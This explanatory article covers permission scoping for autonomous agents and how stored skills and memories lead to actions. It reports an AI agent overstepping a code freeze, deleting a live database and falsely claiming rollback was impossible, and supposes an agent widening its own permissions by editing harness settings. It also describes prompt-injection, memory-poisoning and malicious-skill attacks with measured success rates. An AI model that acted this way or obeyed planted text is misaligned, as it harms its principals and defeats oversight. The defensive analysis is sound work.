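# Permission scoping for autonomous agents: writing skills and memory versus acting in the world

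## What an agent is and how its permissions work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a program that does one kind of job, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or making a payment. The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that reads this text and can run or block the tool calls in it.

Agents use their tools for two purposes. They save information for their own later use, such as a procedure that worked or a fact about a customer, and they act on the world by sending messages, making payments, deleting data or publishing content. A permission is a software-enforced rule on what an agent may do, and these two purposes need different rules.

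Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent can read the firm's mailbox, keep files, enter figures in the accounts, make payments from the bank account and send messages to the firm's other agents.

### The agent loop

The owner types a request to deal with the morning's invoices. The harness and the model then go through these steps:

1. The harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the owner's request, the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far.
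2. The model replies with text, with a tool call, or with both. Here it proposes a search of the mailbox for new invoices.
3. The harness checks the proposed call against the permissions. It lets the call through, asks a person, or denies it.
4. If the call goes through, the tool runs and the harness adds the result to the context. If not, the harness adds a message that it rejected the call.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and proposes its next step. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call.

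Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents this cycle for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code. One of its examples is a request to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits the code and runs the tests again, then reports that all three tests pass. That takes four turns, and only the last has no tool call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, describes the same cycle.

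The loop continues after a denial. The model receives the rejection instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is often what the user would want, but a rule that blocks one route to an outcome does not block the others.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Harnesses commonly use three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule holds it until a person confirms it, and a deny rule blocks it. A rule can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it. In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a narrower deny rule leaves the tool visible and blocks only the matching calls.

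Rules overlap, so the order in which the harness checks them matters. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides. Anthropic points out that a narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The software company Docker has its own harness, which checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*. Suppose the firm writes an allow rule for everything the bank tool can do and an ask rule for payments. Under Claude Code's order, a person sees each payment before it goes out, but under Docker's, the allow rule matches first and the payment goes out without a prompt.

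When no rule covers a call, Docker's harness labels it safe, destructive or unknown, and the mode the user has picked determines what happens next. Strict mode asks about every call. Balanced mode runs the safe calls and asks about the rest. Restricted mode, which is for agents that run unattended, runs the safe calls and denies the rest. Autonomous mode runs every call that a remaining deny rule or mandatory check does not catch.

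Rules that match the wording of a command have a known weakness, because the same program can usually be run with a differently worded command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. Docker similarly warns that its own rules help prevent accidents, but that an untrusted agent needs a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach and is outside the agent's control. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the subject as what an agent can touch and when it must ask. A sandbox enforces the first of these even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

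### Why an instruction is not a permission

The owner could also write into the agent's prompt that it must never pay a large invoice without checking first. This instruction becomes part of the context and influences which tool calls the model proposes. Unlike a permission, it has no effect on step 3 of the loop. According to Anthropic, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

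UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, another set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 case in which the difference led to data loss. An agent on the coding platform Replit was building software for the company SaaStr. On the ninth day of an eleven-day project, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, it ran a destructive change against the live database and erased the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then claimed that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had a credential that opened both the development database and the live one. Course slides are weak evidence about the incident itself, but it is clear enough that no software check could block the model's proposed change before it reached the data.

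Instructions can also be lost when the context nears its size limit. Claude Code then replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request. The model then receives the rules each time, but it may still not follow them. Training can make a model follow instructions more reliably, but only to a degree. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its own specification.

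Instructions are still useful for guidance that nobody could write as a deny rule, such as "Query any invoice that looks odd." An instruction may well be enough where a mistake would do little harm, but it isn't enough for a payment the firm could not recover.

### Skills, memories, principals and scope

An artefact is anything an agent writes and keeps for later use. The main kinds are skills and memories.

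A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such skills, formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C, the applicability condition, returns 1 if the skill fits the agent's observations and goal, and 0 if it does not. The policy π maps the agent's observations and history so far to the next action or to another skill. T, the termination condition, determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. R, the interface, holds the skill's name, inputs and outputs. In practice, much of this may be written as a page of plain English. For a skill that files invoices, C would return 1 when a new invoice has arrived and the goal is to file it. The policy would be to name the document, store it and enter it in the accounts, and T would be met once the entry exists.

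Without skills, an agent has to work out a procedure again each time it does the same job. It is less clear whether the agent should write its own skills. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered performance by 1.3 points.

A memory is a stored fact or preference that the harness puts back into the agent's context in later sessions. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a skill, which encodes how to act, from a memory, which records what happened. The distinction is not always clear. For example, a note that a supplier prefers to be paid on Fridays is a fact, but it also implies when the agent should pay.

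A side-effecting action changes something outside the agent's own stores. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a customer's record are all examples.

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, in this case the firm. The word has an older and slightly different meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. An agent with its own login would count as a principal in this sense, though it still acts for someone else.

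Scope is the agreed set of goals, actions, data, costs and time limits within which an agent may work. OpenAI requires its models to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and when they must stop and ask. An agent's permissions can be wider than its scope. For example, if the harness allows payments, the agent has permission to pay next month's invoices early to earn a discount, but doing so may be outside its scope. OpenAI says the agent should not go outside its scope even when that seems to be in the user's best interest, and should ask for a wider scope instead.

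### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Much of the thinking about agents' permissions comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. The paper's example is the military "need-to-know" rule, which gives people only the information their work requires. By the same reasoning, an agent that only files invoices should have no access to the bank account.

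Two principles apply to the rules a harness enforces. The first is that access should depend on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes in an allow list are easier to notice. Someone will notice a harmless tool missing from the allow list the first time the agent needs it, but a dangerous command missing from the deny list causes no visible problem until the agent uses it. The second principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Harness rules alone do not achieve this, because a program the agent has started can contact outside services directly, and allow and deny rules only apply to tool calls.

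A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because it has no way to tell whose authority it is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's request, which it could not keep apart. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its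 holder to use it. The compiler would use its own capability to write statistics and the user's capability to write debugging output, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Security researchers call this form indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something that it will read.

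The post's title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which text from a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from other text. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything in its context, where the owner's request and a stranger's email appear in the same form. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, and OpenAI instructs its models to give tool outputs no authority by default. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder but doubts that they will ever stop it, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to plan for the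 worst an attacker could do with direct use of the model's tools. He bases his argument on how the models work and gives no attack rates, so the post doesn't establish how often an injection would succeed against a well-trained model. His argument is still a strong one for a firm whose agent reads strangers' emails and can also pay money out.

### The invoice agent's four steps

The invoice agent opens an email from a regular supplier with an invoice and a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. During the session, the agent proposes four actions: writing a skill for filing invoices, based on how it has just filed this one; saving a memory that the supplier's bank details have changed; paying the invoice; and asking the purchasing department's agent to confirm that the firm placed the order.

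Writing the skill and saving the memory change only the agent's own stores. Paying the invoice affects the bank and the supplier. Sending the question to the purchasing department's agent also has an effect outside those stores, even though the question stays within the firm, because it enters the context of another agent with its own tools.

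## Why writing a skill or memory differs from acting in the world

Two of the invoice agent's four actions, writing a skill and writing a memory, seem to need much less supervision than the others, although the owner could insist on approving all four. A skill or memory in a private store has no effect until the harness loads it. Until then the owner can read, correct or delete it without anyone outside the firm having to know it existed. A payment takes effect as soon as the bank accepts it, and a message can change what its recipient does within seconds. This difference is the basic argument for giving an agent more freedom to write skills and memories than to act in the world.

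### How artefacts and actions compare

| | Skill or memory in a private store | Payment or email |
|---|---|---|
| Who it affects | At first, only the agent and its principal | The recipient, and often other people |
| When | After activation, perhaps weeks later | As soon as the tool runs |
| Reversibility | The owner can usually delete it, but this does not undo actions it has already influenced | The sender usually cannot take back an email, and may need the recipient's help to recover a payment |
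| Visibility | The owner can read it before activation, but may never look | The recipient sees the result and may complain if it is wrong |
| Duration | Until somebody deletes or replaces it | A single event, though its consequences may last |

The first three rows support looser rules for artefacts. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls whose effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse. It also tells models to prefer steps they can easily reverse themselves over steps the user would have to put right. An unwanted memory that no session has loaded is about as easy to reverse as anything an agent does.

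A memory that contains somebody's secret does that person no harm while it stays in a private store. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the October 2026 edition, describes a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The memory is acceptable, but under OpenAI's rule the email should mention only dietary restrictions.

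Errors in skills and memories are harder to notice than mistaken actions, and they last longer. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the right one will eventually ask for the money. A faulty skill produces no such complaint on its own, and the owner may see several bad results before tracing them to the skill. The skill also outlasts the task that produced it. OpenAI requires every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the model must stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope. The timer doesn't remove skills, so a skill from Monday's task can influence work the owner authorises on Friday, even if the owner doesn't know the skill exists.

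### When the difference disappears

The argument for looser rules depends on somebody being able to inspect an artefact before activation. If the harness automatically loads whatever the agent has saved, there may be no time for inspection. The summary that replaces older messages when the context fills up is an extreme case, because the model continues from it immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a test in which a model, while summarising its progress on a coding task, added an unrelated instruction describing itself as free of an assistant's obligations. The case shows that a model can write instructions nobody asked for into text it will soon read again. It is not evidence that such text causes harm, because OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour when it resumed work.

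Automatic loading can also give an artefact more authority than it should have. OpenAI's rules give a model's own earlier messages no authority over what it does next, but the application sets each message's role, which determines its authority. If the harness copies saved memories into the developer's standing instructions, a note that the agent took from a stranger's email may later appear to be an instruction from the developer.

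A shared store also weakens the distinction between writing a skill and acting in the world. If the purchasing department's agent loads skills from the same folder as the invoice agent, saving a skill there is closer to publishing it, since it may affect people who never dealt with the invoice agent and don't know where the skill came from. Deleting the original may not remove copies that other agents have made. OpenAI counts changes to external documents as side effects, and a skill in a folder that other departments use fits that description better than a private note does.

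The store may also contain the rules the harness enforces. If the agent's writable folder includes the harness's settings file, the agent can turn an ask rule into an allow rule with an ordinary file edit. The edit changes nothing outside the firm, and the owner could reverse it in seconds, but the next payment will go out without a prompt. OpenAI lists expanding permissions as a separate side effect.

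The hardest case is a skill or memory that changes which permitted action the agent chooses without changing its permissions. This is often what the user wants. Clubic describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT checks with him first and places the order if he confirms the exception. If he asks for cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without checking. ChatGPT has the same ability to order food in both cases, and the stored instruction affects only whether it checks first.

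The same mechanism can make the invoice agent pay a thief. Clubic reports another OpenAI example, in which ChatGPT may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking but must stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Suppose the invoice agent has this rule and saves new bank details from the supplier's email as a memory. If it then checks the next invoice against its memory rather than the firm's accounts, the details will match and it will have no reason to stop. An attacker may have planted the false details, as researchers have done in experiments, but an honest mistake in the supplier's email would have the same effect.

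### Using a right and changing who holds it

Computer scientists studied writable permission rules long before there were AI agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o, such as the right to read it. A configuration (S, O, P) consists of the current subjects S, the current objects O and the matrix P.

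The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command can first test whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it performs a series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one example, a program called Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. Sam then runs a command that checks this ownership and gives another program, Joe, the right to read Data by entering it in Joe's row. When Joe reads the file, it uses that right without changing who holds it.

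The invoice agent's permissions fit the same matrix. Suppose it may add entries to the accounts but not delete them. Adding an entry uses a right without changing the matrix. If the agent can also edit the harness's settings, it can add the right to delete to its own row, and the harness will then permit the deletion. A firm that allows every file edit because "it's only text" therefore also allows the agent to expand its own permissions.

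Harrison and colleagues say that a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting configuration is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. A leak is not necessarily bad, since Sam leaks the right to read Data by sharing the file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix and asking whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further. In the firm's case, this would mean removing the owner but keeping the agent, because a stranger's email might mislead it.

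The main result is that this question is undecidable in general: no algorithm can answer it correctly for every configuration of every protection system. The proof shows that a protection system can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. It works as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
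2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. One further right marks the machine's position on the tape and its current state.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command, or a pair of commands, that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if, and only if, the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

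The result still allows proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single basic operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. Even Sam's first command needs two operations, one to create the file and one to record the ownership. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard these simple systems are to analyse, but their correction doesn't change the general result. The question is also decidable if no new subjects or objects can be created, though the answer may take far too long to compute. Other designs are much easier to check. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described one whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

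The simplest restriction for a harness is to keep the permission rules where none of the agent's tools can write. The agent then can't change its own row of the access matrix, so the firm doesn't need to work out what rights a long series of changes might give it. The same restriction applies to anything else the harness treats as a rule. If a skill can include a list of tools that the harness will run without asking, saving the skill adds rights to the matrix, even though the rest of the skill is ordinary prose.

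The comparison does not extend to the text of a skill or memory, because the matrix does not represent the contents of files, and Harrison and colleagues deliberately left out what programs do with their rights. Saving the new bank details to the invoice agent's memory changes no cell. The agent has the same right to make payments before and after, so an analysis of the matrix would find no leak even though the money went to the wrong account. The undecidability result isn't about the meaning of a skill's text, so it is no evidence that reviewing skills is hopeless. For the same reason, a proof that no right can leak would not show that a skill is harmless.

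### What an error costs

A calculation with invented figures shows why a saved skill or memory can deserve more scrutiny than an action, even though it does nothing at first. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error in an email to a customer, and the error would cost the firm €500. The expected loss is 0.01 × €500 = €5.

Now suppose the agent writes a skill for such emails, again with a 1% chance of a €500 error. If the skill contains the error, every email that follows it repeats the error. If the agent uses the skill 200 times before anyone notices, the expected loss is 0.01 × 200 × €500 = €1,000.

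Having a person review either the email or the skill costs €20 and catches 90% of errors. Reviewing the email saves €4.50 on average, so the firm loses €15.50. Reviewing the skill saves €900, a net gain of €880. With these figures, reviewing the skill is worth the cost if the agent will use it at least five times.

The skill has the same expected loss as the work it replaces. If the agent wrote 200 separate emails, each with its own 1% chance of error, the expected loss would also be €1,000. The separate emails would probably contain about two errors, while the skill would most likely contain none but carry a 1% chance of losing €100,000. The skill also puts the whole risk in one document, which a person can review for €20, compared with €4,000 for reviewing 200 separate emails.

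The value of reviewing the skill changes if somebody also checks each email before it goes out. The table assumes that these checks also catch 90% of errors, and that a miss on one email doesn't make a miss on the next more likely.

| What the firm checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| The skill, once | €20 | €100 | €120 |
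| Each email, by a person who corrects it but leaves the skill in use | €4,000 | €100 | €4,100 |
| Each email, by a person who withdraws the skill at the first error found | About €3,960 | €0.56 | About €3,961 |
| Each email, by software that costs 5 cents a check and withdraws the skill at the first error found | About €10 | €0.56 | About €10.50 |

If the firm already has the software check in the last row, also reviewing the skill would save only about 50 cents, which does not justify spending €20. The check's saving comes mostly from withdrawing the skill after the first catch. Because the check has a 90% chance of catching the error each time, an average of only 0.11 faulty emails go out before then. If the firm corrects each email it catches but never asks why the same error keeps appearing, the expected loss remains at €100, and reviewing the skill would still save €90.

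The assumption about misses is weak because software that overlooks an error in one email will probably overlook the same error in the next. If it misses the same 10% of errors every time, the expected loss in the last row rises from €0.56 to €100, and it is again worth paying a reviewer who looks for other kinds of error. Checks on later actions can replace a review of the skill only if they can detect the errors the skill is likely to contain. Software can easily compare an account number with the firm's records, but it has more difficulty judging whether a refund policy is fair to customers.

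The figures also depend on the size of the loss. With the same 1% chance of error, a €20 review of a single action is worthwhile if the error would cost more than about €2,200. A large payment can therefore justify a review when an email would not, and a skill that the agent will use twice to name files may not need one.

### Allowing self-written skills by default or prohibiting them

A developer could reasonably let an agent save skills and memories without asking, because most are harmless and the owner can delete them. OpenAI warns that users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. An owner who has approved thirty notes about filing in a morning is unlikely to carefully read the next request, which may be for a payment.

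This freedom is less certain to help with skills, because only curated skills helped agents in the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite. This supports having someone edit an agent's draft skills before the harness loads them.

OpenAI's 2025 edition takes the opposite default. It lists self-modification as a high-risk activity, along with hacking, deception, resource acquisition and spawning sub-agents. Its models may not do any of these unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. This rule makes sense because a user agrees to a scope based on how the agent behaves at the time, and an agent that can rewrite its own instructions may later behave differently without the user having reconsidered that scope.

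OpenAI does not define self-modification where it sets out this rule, so it is unclear whether the term covers skills and memories. On a narrow reading, it means changing the model itself or the software that controls it. On a wide reading, it includes any stored text that will influence the agent's later behaviour, so even saving the user's preferred airport would need explicit authorisation. OpenAI's treatment of memory in ChatGPT fits the narrow reading better. According to Clubic, the October 2026 edition instructs the model to use what it has remembered so that users don't have to repeat themselves. It would be odd to encourage this while treating every saved preference as a high-risk act. A skill that contains code, or that alters the agent's standing instructions, is closer to the ordinary meaning of self-modification.

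The October 2026 edition replaced the text containing this rule. Neither Clubic's report nor CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions self-modification, so they don't show whether the revision kept the rule. Developers should check before citing the 2025 wording as OpenAI's current policy.

Other changes in the new edition do affect artefacts. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new section on using context, memory and personalisation proportionately and with respect for the user's privacy and control. OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, where users and developers can override it explicitly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, criticises this move and also reports a new rule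 against getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. A model that wrote a skill so that a later session would do something the current one is not allowed to do would arguably break that rule, whether or not this counts as self-modification.

The two defaults differ less in practice than they seem to, because one authorisation can cover a whole class of writes. OpenAI accepts that a product's design can set the scope, giving the example of a coding tool whose user has switched on an option to apply changes automatically. By the same reasoning, an owner who switches on a memory feature could authorise private notes without approving each one. That authorisation should not extend to the harness's settings or to a folder that other agents use.

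A sensible policy would let the invoice agent save the filing skill as a draft and have somebody read the draft before the harness loads it, since the agent will use the skill many times. The memory about the bank details needs stricter treatment, even though it is much shorter and looks more trivial. The agent may record that an email announced a change, as long as it doesn't treat the new details as correct until somebody has confirmed them with the supplier.

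## How a stored skill or memory leads to an action

Suppose the invoice agent saves the supplier's new bank details as a fact, but the email announcing them came from a thief. A month later, the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier's next invoice, and the money goes to the thief. The false details have to pass through several steps before that payment, and they can drop out at any step.

### From the email to the payment

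1. The agent opens the email and the harness adds its text to the context. This can happen whenever a task involves reading a stranger's words, and a message from another agent can bring in false content in the same way.
2. The agent, or the memory software attached to it, writes the new details to the store. Some software keeps a record of the whole session. Other software uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping, and the details go no further if it leaves them out.
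3. The session ends and the harness clears the context, but the entry stays in the store unless somebody deletes it or a later entry replaces it.
4. The owner asks the agent to pay the next invoice. The memory software searches the store for entries that match the request and adds the best matches to the context. The false details compete with everything else the agent has saved about suppliers and payments.
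5. The model plans the payment. It may use the remembered account number, take the number from the firm's accounts instead, or notice that the two differ.
6. The model proposes a payment to the thief's account. The harness checks the call against the permissions, and if the firm allows payments, the money goes out.

The agent's permissions stay the same throughout, and only the account number is wrong. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored preference can silently set the details of a tool call, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the search returns it more readily.

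*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows planted text through an agent's memory, uses two equations to describe the part of the path that runs through the store. Before session t, the memory software retrieves c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), where M_{t−1} is the memory after the previous session, x_t is the user's request and ρ is the search. After session t, the memory is M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the record of the session and U is whatever the software does to store it. The attacker alters one tool result in one session and changes nothing afterwards, so any effect on a later session has to come through M.

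Skills differ mainly at step 4. The harness usually keeps only each skill's name, location and short description in the context, and the model loads the full text when it judges that the skill fits the task. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a permission condition to this step: A(x, g) = 1 ⇒ T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x). A skill s may activate in state x for goal g only if the agent is allowed to use every tool the skill declares. This would keep a skill that declares the bank tool from activating in a session without payment rights, but it would not stop a harmful skill in a session where the agent is already allowed to make payments.

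### False memories planted in what an agent reads

Yang and colleagues joined ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into long sequences, with a new session for each task. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and recorded what happened in later sessions. The table gives their results for 93 sequences, each limited to one area of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and five open-source memory systems.

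| Memory system | Runs that stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Share of all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and drops the rest. Graphiti's protection came at retrieval. In one banking run, its store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned only short facts that left the text out.

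Each figure in the last column almost exactly equals the product of the two before it. Agents therefore hardly ever did what the attacker wanted in a session that had not retrieved the text, which is good evidence that the memory caused the harmful actions.

These attacks were simple. When Yang and colleagues had a second model repeatedly rewrite the text based on test results, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9% and 46%, depending on the memory system. For Letta, most of the increase came at step 5, where the model acted on 64% of retrievals instead of 24%. Text tuned against GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. These models are recent, but none is its developer's strongest.

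Planted text can also multiply when an agent acts on it, because the record of that session may repeat the false content, which the memory software then saves as a new entry. With A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals in the simple attacks included such a later copy. In the invoice example, the first payment to the thief would leave a record of a successful payment to that account, making the account look more trustworthy the next time. Deleting the original memory would not remove this record.

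Having many ordinary entries in memory gives some protection. Yang and colleagues loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory before some of the runs, and the attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs. Even a low rate per task can lead to repeated harm when an agent handles invoices every day.

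*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to the false bank details example. In its main example, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of such attacks got into memory and about 60% later influenced the agent. The 60% is well above the rates in the table, probably because the attackers wrote each message with a particular later request in mind. The table counts every later task, including those the planted text did not suit.

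The attacker in this experiment only needs to be able to email the user. Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who know only what is public, from employees and suppliers, who know names and current projects and can write a more convincing email. A thief who has read a supplier's correspondence with the firm would have much of the same advantage.

AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, requires the attacker to write directly to the agent's memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack without that requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent to save misleading records. In one test, the aim was to make a hospital agent look up the wrong patient. The attack got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and then succeeded on 76.8% of other users' questions. Dong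 and colleagues ran it on three kinds of agent, with nine targets for each combination of agent, model and dataset, and tested each target with 10 or 30 questions.

MINJA's figures don't carry over well to the invoice agent. The attack depends on users sharing one memory, and the main tests used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On one hospital dataset, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, though it stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and in online shopping. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original tests as largely idealised, and *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks fail against software that selects what to remember. MINJA is still useful evidence that an attacker can add records to a memory without permission to edit it.

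Reading each entry before activation may not be enough to find an attack. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes one that works through several tasks and saved experiences, each of which looks harmless on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time could approve them all.

### Harmful skills written by other people

Telling the model not to follow instructions in outside text may reduce the risk from emails, but it doesn't work for skills, because the agent loads a skill in order to follow its instructions. The model has to work out which instructions are bad, and that may depend on facts outside the skill. For example, an instruction to copy every document to a backup server could be sensible or could be theft, depending on whether the firm or a stranger owns the server.

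*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 skills and 202 pairs of a harmful instruction and an ordinary task. In 126 of the pairs, the instruction could be legitimate in some settings. Without guidance on what the organisation permitted, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these instructions. These rates partly reflect the ambiguity of the instructions, since an agent that obeys a plausible backup rule has not clearly made a mistake.

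A warning that the action broke the organisation's rules lowered the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, averaged over three models. With the warning in place, the rate was 43.7% if the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's short description, which is in the context from the start. Schmotz and colleagues also tested instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all of a user's files. In single attempts, Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%.

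Harmful code in a separate script worked more often than the same kind of instruction in plain text (71.8% versus 53.8% for the ambiguous instructions). In many cases the model ran the script without reading it first. Agents are no better at vetting code they import themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused in only 7.3% of cases, although asking it to assess the project's safety first raised this to 69%.

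The models tested in *Skill-Inject* date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The problem persisted in the next generation. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which reviews several benchmarks, reports attack success rates of 34–57% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different set of tests. Before publishing *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz and colleagues told some model providers, including Anthropic, about their findings so that the providers could strengthen their systems.

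These rates apply only once a harmful skill is in place. The attacker must first get it installed, for example by publishing it in a marketplace or public repository where developers share skills. Schmotz and colleagues expect that users will rarely read a skill closely before installing it, and cite a demonstrated attack through a skill for the personal assistant OpenClaw. The agent must then choose the skill for a task. *SkillJect* (2026), which tested poisoned versions of 100 real skills, counts an attack only after the agent has chosen the skill.

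The benchmarks therefore don't show how likely a firm is to install a harmful skill from a marketplace. *SkillSecurer* describes a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, but researchers generated the malicious ones for testing, so the proportion doesn't indicate how common such skills are in marketplaces. Tests on the collection do show that a marketplace's checks may miss many attacks. Scanners that look for fixed patterns found only 21–35% of the prompt injections and similar attacks, while detectors that use a language model found up to 98%.

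### Skills and memories that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can also write a harmful skill or memory by learning the wrong lesson from its own work. Suppose the invoice agent bases its filing skill on an invoice whose prices include tax, so it writes an instruction to enter the total as it stands. If the next supplier's prices exclude tax, following that instruction produces the wrong entry. A provenance label wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would correctly record that the agent wrote the skill after completing a task successfully.

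Shao and colleagues call harmful drift of this kind "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs unrelated to harmful code and summarised the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with its own strategies in the context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A test with unrelated text of the same length would have shown whether the strategies or simply the longer context caused the change.

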